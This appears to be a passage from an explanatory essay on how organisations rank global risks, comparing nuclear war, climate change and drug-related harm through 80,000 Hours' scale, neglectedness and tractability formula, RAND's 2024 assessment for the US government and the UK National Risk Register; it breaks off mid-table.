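80,000 Hours ranks problems even when nobody yet knows what works, whereas the Copenhagen economists could rank a problem only once somebody had priced a solution to it. The non-profit, which began in Oxford in 2011, advises people on careers that do good and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its public list orders world problems by how much good one more person could do by working on them. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to help others the most with a given amount of money or time.

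### Three factors that multiply

The method began as a way to choose which causes to fund. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) explained that a new project at the charity evaluator GiveWell would look for causes that attract little philanthropic money relative to their importance and the chances of making progress. The project has since become a separate funder, Coefficient Giving, whose *Strategic cause selection* treats its criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness.

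In the informal version, people simply ask how big a problem is, how few resources it gets and how easy it is to make progress. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these questions into quantities that multiply together:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar).

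The fractions on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "Share of problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, the world spends $200 million a year fighting it, and doubling that spending would prevent 10% of the deaths. Solving 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives. Increasing spending by 1% costs $2 million and solves about 0.1% of the problem. An extra $2 million therefore saves about 100 lives, or about $20,000 per life.

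### Why crowded problems score badly

Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour only if extra money achieves less as spending grows. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, showed how this could work for research. Suppose the world has spent *z* on a problem so far, and there is a probability *p* of solving it before the total reaches *y*. If every further doubling of the total is equally likely to bring success, an extra dollar has a *p* / (*z* ln(*y*/*z*)) chance of solving the problem. If a solution one year sooner is worth *B*, the expected benefit of that dollar is

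*B* × (1/*z*) × *p* / ln(*y*/*z*).

These terms match scale, neglectedness and tractability, although Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce them. He applied a version based on yearly spending to nuclear fusion. Assuming spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by the time spending had risen a hundredfold, he estimated that each extra dollar would return about $22.

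Because of the logarithm, tractability usually matters less than the other factors. If the spending needed to solve a problem rises 100,000-fold, from 10 times the present total to a million times, tractability falls only about sixfold. This doesn't hold for problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, or that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars.

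Cotton-Barratt extended the idea from single problems to whole fields, arguing that each doubling of resources tends to produce the same amount of progress. He cited approvals of new medicines in the United States, which have grown only steadily while research spending has grown exponentially. He expected the rule to fail at the very beginning and end of a field. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health, where expanding childhood vaccination in Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300. Those opportunities have mostly gone, and the cheapest programmes now cost about $3,000 per life.

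80,000 Hours converts each factor to a score on which two extra points mean a tenfold difference, so users can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A problem that gets $100 billion a year scores 0 for neglectedness, and one that gets $1 billion scores 4. A problem scores 6 for tractability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it. The organisation is reasonably confident in a comparison when two totals differ by at least 4 points, or a factor of 100. It does not believe the 10,000-fold differences that some totals imply.

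### The formula applied to the three risks

Measured by yearly deaths among people now alive, nuclear war, climate change and drug-related harm are similar in scale, at roughly 500,000 each. Drugs kill about 492,000 people a year by UNODC's count, and the superforecasters' median for large nuclear wars implied at least about 500,000 expected deaths a year. For climate change, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) cites the WHO's projection of 250,000 extra deaths a year and Bressler's estimate of 83 million by 2100 in a world 4.1°C warmer, or about a million a year.

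Spending differs far more:

- **Climate change.** According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the world spends about $1.6 trillion a year on climate finance. That includes private investment in things like solar farms. Philanthropists give $6 billion to $10 billion.
- **Nuclear war.** 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. It counts this as only $1 billion because most of it goes on keeping weapons from terrorists and new states, and little on preventing a large war. Philanthropists give $30 million to $35 million, about a third of the budget of the film *Oppenheimer*.
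- **Drugs.** There is no reliable world total. The American federal government alone spends about $44 billion a year on drug control, roughly half of it on treatment and prevention. Campaigners often quote $100 billion for enforcement worldwide, which serves here as a rough figure for all drug spending.

Nobody knows how much of any of these problems would be solved by doubling the money spent on it, so the table uses an assumed 10% for each. The cost of preventing one death is then yearly spending divided by 50,000, which is 10% of 500,000 deaths.

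| Problem | Deaths a year | Yearly spending | Solved by doubling it | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 500,000 | $1 billion | 10% | $20,000 |
| Drug-related harm | 500,000 | $100 billion | 10% | $2 million |
| Climate change | 500,000 | $1.6 trillion | 10% | $32 million |

Work on nuclear war comes out 100 times more cost-effective than work on drugs and 1,600 times more than work on climate change, entirely because of differences in spending. Using the WHO's figure for climate deaths or Bressler's would change the climate result only twofold in either direction. Lowering one problem's tractability to 1% would make it ten times more expensive to address. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does a little more good than the average dollar in a doubling of spending, but accounting for this would lower all three costs by the same 30%.

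The spending figures are also the most open to dispute. The estimate for nuclear war includes only a tenth of government spending, on the grounds that the rest is badly aimed, while the estimate for drugs includes everything, even policing and prisons that may prevent few deaths. Applying the same discount to both, or to neither, cuts the gap between them from 100 times to 10. Comparing only philanthropic money would cut the gap between climate change and nuclear war from 1,600 times to between 170 and 330.

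Direct estimates suggest that the climate result is badly wrong. Bressler estimates one death for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a project that avoids emissions at $50 a tonne would prevent a death for about $220,000, less than a hundredth of the $32 million in the table. Much of the $1.6 trillion buys electricity and cars that people would have paid for in some form anyway, so it is a poor measure of the effort put into the problem. The nuclear crisis network was estimated to cost $40,000 to $420,000 per death prevented. It would be cheaper still if the average war killed far more than 10 million people, but its advantage over the climate project would be far smaller than 1,600 times.

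The drug result depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Harm Reduction International, a campaigning organisation, found only $151 million for services such as clean needles and methadone in poorer countries in 2022, about 6% of what those countries needed. UNODC attributes about 300,000 drug deaths worldwide to hepatitis C and HIV. If we assume that the infections these services prevent kill 200,000 people a year in poorer countries, and that doubling the funding would prevent 10% of those deaths, the cost is about $7,500 per death prevented, which beats nuclear war. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to do better than broad ones, and that anyone with a motive can make a problem look more pressing by redefining it.

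### Where the three stand on the list

80,000 Hours ranks risks from artificial intelligence and catastrophic pandemics at the top of its list. Conflict between great powers comes lower, followed by factory farming, wild animal suffering and global health, with climate change last in the main list. Nuclear war no longer has its own place because *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) made it part of great power conflict. The organisation still recommends working on the lowest-ranked problems, since it considers them far more pressing than most of what people work on.

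80,000 Hours moved climate change down its ranking in October 2024, noting that climate finance had nearly doubled since its previous review, from $640 billion to $1.265 trillion, and that forecasts of warming had fallen over the past decade. It still wanted the world to spend more on climate change, which it considered roughly comparable to global health as a problem. It also acknowledged that climate change is easier to make progress on than most global catastrophic risks, because anybody can measure success in tonnes of emissions.

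80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20% to 50%, and the chance that one kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about one in ten. That gives a person roughly a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, which 80,000 Hours compares with the chance of dying from alcohol or drugs. The figure is close to the share of deaths worldwide caused by illegal drugs, 0.8%, but alcohol causes about 4%.

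80,000 Hours' estimates of existential risk don't fit together well. It puts the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 10,000. Its *Climate change* profile puts the chance that warming directly causes extinction below 1 in a million, but its guess is that warming adds about 1 in 10,000 by worsening other dangers, such as great power war. The same profile calls climate change more than ten times less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. An earlier version, quoted by a commenter on *Climate change problem profile*, made the same comparison but put the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000, so the comparison may not have been updated when the estimates changed. If both current estimates are right, the two problems are about equal on this measure and differ only in neglectedness.

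*Does climate change deserve more attention within EA* argued in 2019 that effective altruism had unjustly neglected climate change. *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019) proposed raising its neglectedness score from 2 to 4, which would bring its total score to 24. The two extra points mean treating climate change as ten times more neglected. On 80,000 Hours' current scale, a 4 corresponds to spending of $1 billion a year, while total climate finance would score below zero. Estimates of neglectedness can therefore differ a thousandfold depending on whether analysts count all climate spending or only the money they consider well targeted.

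Drug-related harm isn't on the main list, although the organisation has an older profile on smoking in poor countries. The best-known case for drug policy within effective altruism came from the philosopher Michael Plant, who argued in 2017 that changing drug laws might be one of the best available ways to make people alive today happier. He expected much of the benefit to come from more research into psychedelic drugs as treatments for depression and anxiety, and from better access to opioids for patients in poor countries with severe pain, rather than from fewer overdoses. He therefore counted the good that bans prevent, as well as the harm that drugs do, as part of the problem's scale. That is a reasonable definition, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on how well psychedelic treatments work outside small trials.

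All these ratings may go out of date. 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on artificial intelligence, and it no longer actively investigates unrelated problems.

### Ninety-nine per cent and a hundred per cent

The philosopher Derek Parfit ended his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. The earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction could prevent nearly all of human history.

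Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, quantified the argument in 2013. If a billion people could live on earth at any time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, the future would hold 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. By Bostrom's figure, a nuclear risk of 1 in 10,000 means an expected loss of a trillion lives. That is 20,000 times the toll of a century of drug deaths at the present rate, so anyone who accepts the calculation has little reason to examine the drug figures.

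Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known estimates of the risks themselves. It puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, mostly from artificial intelligence (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30). Nuclear war and climate change each get 1 in 1,000. Ord knew of no convincing route from either to extinction, and his odds largely reflect the chance that scientists have missed something. In a 2024 talk, he said that the climate risk had fallen because forecasts of emissions and the upper estimates of climate sensitivity had both come down, but that the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race had worsened the nuclear outlook.

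Despite its focus on future generations, 80,000 Hours gives extinction much less weight than Bostrom's argument would. The table in its framework equates a 0.01% cut in extinction risk with saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. If the 8.2 billion people now alive have about 40 years left each, a 0.01% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 33 million years, which the yearly saving would exceed in just over three years. The table therefore gives future people some weight, but far less than if it counted 10¹⁶ future lives. The 500,000 deaths a year expected from nuclear war, at 40 years each, come to 20 million years of life, twice what the table assigns to a 0.01% chance of extinction. Nuclear war's high rating therefore doesn't depend on extinction. 80,000 Hours agrees, calling it one of the most pressing problems even with existential catastrophe set aside.

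### Does the future really outweigh everything?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future people matter, but argues that the arithmetic leaves out the risks they will face themselves. Suppose each century of human life is worth *v*, and every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future, starting with this century, is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

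If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of surviving the century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*, and the value of the future rises in proportion. The gain is

[*fr* / (1 − *r*)] × [*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*] = *fv*.

Even removing all of this century's risk (*f* = 1) is worth only one century of human life, however long the future could be, because the survivors would still face the risk in later centuries. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 80 million.

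The ranking of nuclear war and drugs can depend on the total risk of human extinction. If that risk is one in six per century, a nuclear risk of 1 in 10,000 makes up 0.06% of it. At 100 million births a year, a century of human life is 10 billion lives, so removing the nuclear risk is worth 0.06% of that, or about 6 million lives. That is well below the 50 million people whom drugs would kill in a century, though it excludes deaths from a nuclear war that humanity survived. If the total risk is only one in 1,000 per century, the same nuclear risk is a tenth of it, and removing it is worth a billion lives. High estimates of the total risk therefore make each step towards preventing extinction worth less, although people often cite them as a reason to put extinction first.

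Ord and others reply that the present is an unusually dangerous time. If humanity survives the next century or two and then brings the risk of extinction close to zero, the future could still be enormously long. Thorstad's algebra allows for this, but he doubts that anybody has good evidence the risk will fall so far so soon. His argument is the stronger one for now. A permanent drop in risk is possible, but nobody has shown that it is fairly likely, as it would need to be for a ranking to let extinction outweigh every other harm.

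Governments don't need to settle this debate, according to the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only a country's present citizens, already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. For example, a $400 billion programme that cut the chance of everyone dying by one in 1,000 would prevent 330,000 American deaths on average, at about $1.2 million each. American regulators accept costs of more than $10 million per death prevented. Shulman and Thornley also object that the argument from future generations would require people now alive to make extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk, which voters would never accept. Their own case still depends on somebody knowing how to reduce the risk by that much for that money. It is a stronger basis for a public budget than Bostrom's, because voters who don't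 care about the distant future can accept it.

Most people don't share Parfit's view without prompting. In experiments published in 2019 with about 2,500 British and American participants, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Only about a quarter thought more was lost in going from 80% to extinction than in going from no catastrophe to 80%. The share rose to about half when participants were told to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they were told that survivors would go on to build a very good future. People seem to focus on the immediate deaths and think little about the future unless somebody raises it. This weakens any claim that the public has considered Parfit's argument and rejected it, though telling participants to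 think about the long term also hints at the answer.

### Objections to the formula

John Halstead, then a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, objected that the three factors are redundant. Estimating tractability as the formula defines it requires knowing how much of the problem a given increase in money would solve. Anyone who knows that can work out the good done per dollar without measuring the whole problem or total spending on it. He would instead define tractability as the share of a problem that each extra dollar solves, with neglectedness as one of several things that affect it. An analyst would first compare problems by the ratio of size to spending, then judge whether political opposition, weak incentives or the need for many countries to cooperate should change the order. This method gives no total score, which Halstead thought appropriate for such rough information.

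Defenders of the formula answer that its parts are often easier to estimate than the whole. 80,000 Hours agrees that a direct calculation makes sense where good data exist, and recommends the framework mainly for political campaigning, original research and problems with no proven solution. That division is sensible. The price of hepatitis C tablets and the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide are known well enough for a direct calculation, so the $32 million figure for climate change is useless as a guide. No such data exist for nuclear diplomacy, so the formula is more useful there, although a user still has to guess what share of the problem doubling the resources would solve.

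Spending can also mislead when a project does little good until every part is in place, because, as *Against neglectedness* points out, the first dollars may then achieve less than the last. An arms control treaty that lacks one crucial signature may do almost no good. 80,000 Hours scores such cases by their expected value, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. This works if each extra dollar raises the chance of success, but not if a project fails completely below some minimum budget. *Against neglectedness* also argues that even a brief study of a problem is better evidence than its level of funding. Some evidence of that kind exists for nuclear war. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, a new consortium of funders received nearly 500 applications in its first round and awarded $5.4 million, out of more than $68 million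 in proposals it found promising. Longview is raising money for the same field, so it has a reason to see promise, but a list of unfunded projects is better evidence of what the next dollar would achieve than the field's total funding.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, objects to scoring risks separately when they affect one another. A policy that eased tension between India and Pakistan over water could reduce the danger of nuclear war and help both countries cope with warming, but a ranking by problem would credit the policy to only one of the two. 80,000 Hours accepts that climate change could make a great power war more likely. It replies that tackling a threat directly is usually more effective, and that work on any problem can help with others, since fewer conflicts would also make it easier for countries to agree on emission cuts.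 This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but it assumes that each policy has one main target.

Baum has also argued that tractability depends partly on attention. Progress may be easier on a problem that voters and ministers already care about, because officials respond and parliaments pass laws. In the formula, attention mostly counts as a sign that the best opportunities have gone. The history of solar power supports Baum. Germany spent heavily on subsidies for solar panels in the 2000s, and 80,000 Hours notes that this helped to cut their cost by 92% between 2000 and 2020. Later buyers got more clean electricity per dollar because of this earlier spending. 80,000 Hours allows for increasing returns of this kind mainly within organisations and in fields with fewer than about 100 people, and the solar industry is neither.

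## RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risk for the US government

80,000 Hours makes its list for people choosing a career. Governments need a similar list so their emergency agencies can decide which disasters to plan for. In December 2022, the US Congress ordered an assessment of the worst disasters through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of the defence authorisation for 2023. The job went to the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs federal disaster relief. They turned to RAND, a non-profit research institute that does much of its work for the American government.

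### What the Act covers

The U.S. Code defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and a global catastrophic risk as one that comes from events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The first definition is narrower than the philosophical one, so a collapse from which survivors never recovered would not count as an existential risk under American law.

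The Act names six examples of such threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies. Illegal drugs aren't among them. Because these are only examples, officials could have added others, but RAND assessed only these six, treating artificial intelligence as the main emerging technology.

The Act defines a "catastrophic incident" more loosely, as a disaster with extraordinary casualties or disruption. This may include a disaster with "a sustained national impact over a prolonged period". America's overdose epidemic has had such an impact, but it is hard to describe as a disaster that sets back civilisation.

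Homeland Security had to report to Congress by December 2023 and must do so again every ten years. It must also work with FEMA and other agencies to add a strategy for protecting civilians after a catastrophe to the government's emergency plans. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced catastrophic incident annex* requires this strategy to provide for civilians' basic needs. RAND announced its assessment in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter dated 31 October, ten months after the deadline for the first report.

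### How RAND compared the threats

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews published research on the six threats. For each, it examines what causes the threat, what harm it could do, how good the evidence is, how the risk will change over the next decade and what could reduce it.

RAND considered four kinds of harm. The first is deaths, in broad bands from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". The second is damage to ecosystems, described by its severity, extent and duration. The third is the breakdown of economies and governments. The fourth, "reduced human capability", draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and covers the loss of things such as health, relationships and control over one's surroundings. RAND added the last three because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still stop a society from functioning.

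RAND also charted the threats by how far their consequences would spread and how good the evidence is. Climate change appears twice. Stronger hurricanes and other familiar hazards are among the regional, well-understood risks, which FEMA can plan for in its usual way. Crossing the thresholds of large natural systems, such as ice sheets, could affect the whole world, and scientists know much less about when that would happen. For risks like these, RAND recommends research and plans that would work tolerably well in many possible futures, rather than a plan that is best for one.

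Willis and colleagues decided against centering their assessment on probability multiplied by harm, the usual way to compare such different risks. They argued that evidence for the probabilities is too thin for several of the threats, and that asking experts would not make up for it. They also thought the threats arise from such different processes that a table of probabilities would "submerge more information than it would reveal". An account of how a disaster unfolds can show a planner where to intervene. RAND illustrates this with a severe solar storm, which isn't on Congress's list. Engineers could shield the electric grid, operators could shut it down on warning, utilities could stockpile transformers, and governments could store food for a long blackout.

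This is a good way to find things to do, but it doesn't help much with dividing a budget between them. It also leaves out more than it needs to, because even a very wide range of probabilities can be informative. If the annual chance of a nuclear war that kills 300 million people is between 0.01% and 1%, its expected toll is between 30,000 and 3 million deaths a year. A health ministry therefore can't treat the risk as negligible next to drugs, though the range is too wide to show which is worse.

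RAND gives probabilities where the physical evidence supports them. It estimates that a supervolcanic eruption occurs about once every 15,000 years and a globally devastating asteroid impact about once every 10 million years.

### Nuclear war

Willis and colleagues expect that a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and possibly billions indirectly, and destroy hundreds of trillions of dollars in economic value. Industry may be even more vulnerable than people. Willis and colleagues cite a 1960s calculation by the Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven that a 400-megaton attack large enough to kill a quarter of the Soviet population would destroy half of Soviet industry.

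RAND's assessment collects estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. An 80% chance by 2100 is equivalent to about 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war from 1949 to today would have been about one in five, so the absence of one since then is evidence against the highest estimates but doesn't rule them out. Martin Hellman's estimate of roughly 1% a year implies a 54% chance by 2100, and his range of 0.3% to 3% a year implies about 21% to 90%.

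RAND's table of forecasts understates Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war by a factor of ten, which matters for a ranking. The table gives 0.01%, but Ord's figure in *The Precipice* is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

The assessment is also inconsistent about extinction. Its summary lists human extinction as a possible result of the ecological damage from a nuclear war, but the chapter on nuclear war concludes that extinction is unlikely unless somebody designs and uses weapons for that purpose. The chapter's view is better supported. Willis and colleagues calculate that hitting every city of at least 10 million people with fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, even on worst-case assumptions. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs put up between 750 million and 2,500 million tonnes. Attacks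 on every city of more than a million people could reach that range, but only if every city burned as badly as in the worst case, which they consider implausible. Even Alan Robock, the nuclear winter researcher, said that civilisation would be lost but "we probably couldn't make ourselves go extinct that way".

Fallout could in principle be worse. In 1976 the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that one megaton of fission exploded at ground level would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. At that rate, 60,000 such bombs could cover the earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, and only people in good shelters would be likely to survive. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most were far smaller than a megaton. RAND thinks an arsenal able to threaten everyone is technically possible but very unlikely.

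RAND expects the risk of nuclear war to rise over the next decade because China is expanding its arsenal and arms control is breaking down. Shelters, missile defences and food stockpiles might reduce deaths, but RAND considers them expensive and of uncertain value. Some strategists oppose shelters because they think leaders are less likely to start a war when their own people are exposed to it.

### Climate change

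RAND puts the chance of more than 2°C of warming this century above 90%. It considers that much warming catastrophic for some places and regions, but not for the world as a whole. In one local example, the number of snow crabs in the eastern Bering Sea fell by more than 10 billion between 2018 and 2021 after a series of marine heatwaves. The fishery closed, and the yearly tax revenue of one largely indigenous Alaskan community that depended on it fell from about $2.5 million to $200,000.

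RAND took its probabilities for the century from a UN Environment Programme report.

| Warming above pre-industrial level | Probability this century |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5°C | 0% |
| 1.5°C to 2°C | 7% |
| 2°C to 2.5°C | 37% |
| 2.5°C to 3°C | 36% |
| 3°C to 4°C | 19% |
| Over 4°C | 1% |

The text of the assessment puts the chance of passing 4°C at less than 1%, but the table gives a 20% chance of at least 3°C, the level at which Kemp and colleagues begin to call climate change extreme. These probabilities assume that governments keep to their present policies and their commitments under the 2015 Paris Agreement. RAND lists a resurgence of emissions among the ways that severe warming could happen, so the chance of passing 4°C is probably higher than 1%. The other ways are a climate more sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists expect, societies reaching the limits of what they can adapt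 to, and failures that spread from one system to another.

Harvest failures that hit several major grain regions in the same year are the hardest kind to estimate. RAND found estimates of their probability ranging from 0.25% to 50% a year in today's climate, depending on the regions and crops.

*Climate Endgame* sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at the deaths of a quarter of humanity, or about 2 billion people, and RAND used the same threshold. It found no published study that projected close to that many deaths from climate change, even over a century. It concluded that the warming now projected has a low but not zero probability of threatening civilisation. Unlike for nuclear war, it found many tested ways to reduce the danger, such as cutting emissions and moving people away from flooding coasts.

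### Ten million deaths, but over how long?

Besides the threshold of a quarter of humanity, RAND considered one from a paper submitted to the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which defines a global catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion of damage. If these two figures represent equal harm, one death is equivalent to $1 million of damage. That is about ten times Lomborg's value for a life in the poorer half of the world and less than a tenth of the value American regulators use.

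The paper's definition doesn't set a period in which the deaths must occur. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, and hardly anyone calls either a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues infer that the definition is meant for new events that start suddenly, and point out that civilisation has carried on despite these diseases. But that reading seems to leave out gradual damage from climate change, so they used the threshold alongside other measures and counted slow harms as well. Their own scale still counts only deaths "within a few years", which would put drugs in its lowest band.

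The table adds up drug and climate deaths over longer periods, assuming each yearly figure stays constant.

| Cause | Deaths a year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Time to reach 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, direct deaths only | 172,500 | 1.7 million | 5.2 million | 58 years |
| Drugs, UNODC's total | 492,000 | 4.9 million | 14.8 million | 20 years |
| Drugs, alcohol and tobacco | 11.1 million | 111 million | 333 million | 11 months |
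| Climate change, WHO projection for 2030 to 2050 | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 7.5 million | 40 years |
| Climate change, a later projection for 2050 | 529,000 | 5.3 million | 15.9 million | 19 years |

The Act asked for an assessment of the next 30 years. On UNODC's figures, illegal drugs would comfortably exceed the threshold of 10 million deaths in that time. Climate change would also exceed it on the higher projection, which comes from a study of food production, though the projected yearly toll is for 2050 and would be lower before then. A nuclear war with a 0.25% chance each year and 200 million deaths would have an expected toll of 15 million over the 30 years, but there is a 93% chance that it wouldn't happen in that time.

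Climate change would cross the $10 trillion threshold more easily. RAND reports that most studies put the cost of warming in 2100 at 1% to 2% of world output, or $4 trillion to $8 trillion a year. At that rate, total damage would pass the threshold within three years.

Adding up deaths without a time limit can make almost any cause of death look catastrophic. A cause that kills a thousand people a day reaches 10 million deaths in about 27 years. The choice of time limit therefore largely determines which problems meet the threshold for a catastrophe.

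An emergency agency has good reason to treat sudden deaths differently, because 15 million deaths in a week would overwhelm hospitals in a way that the same number over 30 years would not. Leaving drugs out of the Act is therefore sensible, but that doesn't show that reducing drug-related harm deserves less money. Climate change is on the list mainly because it might set off a wider collapse. Its projected yearly deaths are no more sudden than those from drugs. RAND acknowledged that leaving out existing causes of death could affect public priorities. It quoted Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's warning that it would be perverse if studying possible catastrophes were to "drain attention away from actual catastrophes that are occurring".

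### Expected value and its critics

RAND's 2024 assessment set out the main positions on what people owe to one another. Utilitarians want the policy with the greatest expected benefit, which can put preventing extinction first if they count everyone who might live in future. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that this amounts to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Others object that no one can feel sympathy for trillions of hypothetical people, or that concern for them takes money and attention from people who are suffering now.

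Contractualists reject the adding-up itself. In the version the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, a policy is acceptable if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person's objection has to stand on its own. Suppose one programme would cut the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 200 million people from 0.25% to 0.225%. It would save 50,000 lives a year on average by lowering everybody's chance of dying by about 1 in 164,000. Another programme at the same cost would treat a million people who are dependent on opioids, lower each one's chance of dying that year by 1 in 100, and save 10,000 lives. (All these numbers are invented.)

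Expected value favours the first programme. A contractualist may favour the second, because each patient has about 1,600 times as much at stake as any one person protected from war and, on this view, many small claims don't add up to a large one. But contractualists disagree about whether to discount a claim by its probability. If they don't, someone who would die in the war has as strong a claim as someone who would die of an overdose. The case for expected value is stronger here, since the extra 40,000 lives belong to real people even though nobody can name them in advance. The contractualist objection is stronger when most of the benefit goes to people who may never exist.

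RAND also mentions virtue ethics, which bases decisions on what a person of good character would do. Such a person might put neighbours and vulnerable people first, which would raise the priority of harms people already suffer, such as drug dependence. Critics say both alternatives can be parochial and, without expected value, give officials less guidance about what to fund.

Willis and colleagues looked for policies that all these ethical views could support, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus". This is partly why they described several kinds of harm instead of adding them into one score. They favoured measures that help people both now and in a catastrophe. Stronger local emergency services, for example, are useful after a hurricane and might save lives after a nuclear attack. But an arms control office and a methadone clinic have little in common,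 and a government that can afford only one of them would still have to choose between the ethical views.

RAND also overstates the disagreement by linking expected value so closely to future generations. Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on future generations.

### Reception and what followed

Roger Pielke Jr., one of the critics of *Climate Endgame*, welcomed the assessment two weeks after it appeared. In *Global Existential Risks*, he stressed that it doesn't identify climate change as an existential risk and said that worry about the climate shouldn't overshadow other dangers. He was right about extinction, but he also described the climate risks in the assessment as local and regional, not global, which leaves out the low but real chance of a global catastrophe that RAND described. Other organisations rank the risks differently. The Swedish Global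 Challenges Foundation put climate change first in its list of catastrophic risks in December 2025, according to the World Academy of Art and Science.

RAND recommended regular risk assessments, more federal research and international cooperation. But in 2025 and 2026, much of the debate in Washington was about whether FEMA could cope with ordinary disasters. President Trump set up a council in January 2025 to review the agency. The next month GAO, Congress's audit office, added federal disaster aid to its list of high-risk government programmes. The Congressional Research Service reports that FEMA has complained of staff shortages, too little disaster money and operational strain.

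In May 2026 FEMA (2026) was inviting public comments on the council's recommendations. Members of Congress had proposed their own reform, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act. A draft from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2025) would make preparing for "catastrophic incidents" part of FEMA's mission. The Act was still a bill in July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) explained its provisions.

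The 2022 Act's definitions were still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Definitions*, a copy of the code. The next report to Congress isn't due until December 2033. Pielke wanted an update every year or two, covering more risks. More frequent updates would make particular sense for nuclear war, because RAND warns that leaders' decisions can change that risk rapidly.

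## The UK National Risk Register and the Chronic Risks Analysis

The British government already revises its list of national risks about as often as Pielke wanted for the American one. It published editions of the National Risk Register in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which officials use to plan for emergencies. British officials assign a probability band to almost every risk they publish, whereas RAND avoided a table of probabilities. The newest edition covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, for a total of 95, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

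### How a risk gets its place on the grid

For each risk, such as flooding or terrorism, officials write and score a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of that risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The scenario for river flooding, for example, is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

Officials then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards. For malicious acts such as cyber attacks, they use two years because these threats can change much faster, and they consider what the attacker wants to do, what the attacker is capable of and how vulnerable the target is.

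Officials score the scenario's impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour (including public outrage), security, international order and the environment. For the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), they scored each dimension from 0 to 5 and combined the scores into one without publishing the formula. The 2026 guide describes the overall score as driven by the most severe consequences, which suggests that one very high score can raise it. The drug panels published their weights, so anybody could check how far the ranking depended on them, but nobody outside government can do the same for the register.

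The two scores place each risk on a five-by-five grid. The table gives the likelihood bands and the examples of deaths and costs from the 2025 edition.

| Score | Chance of the worst case | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
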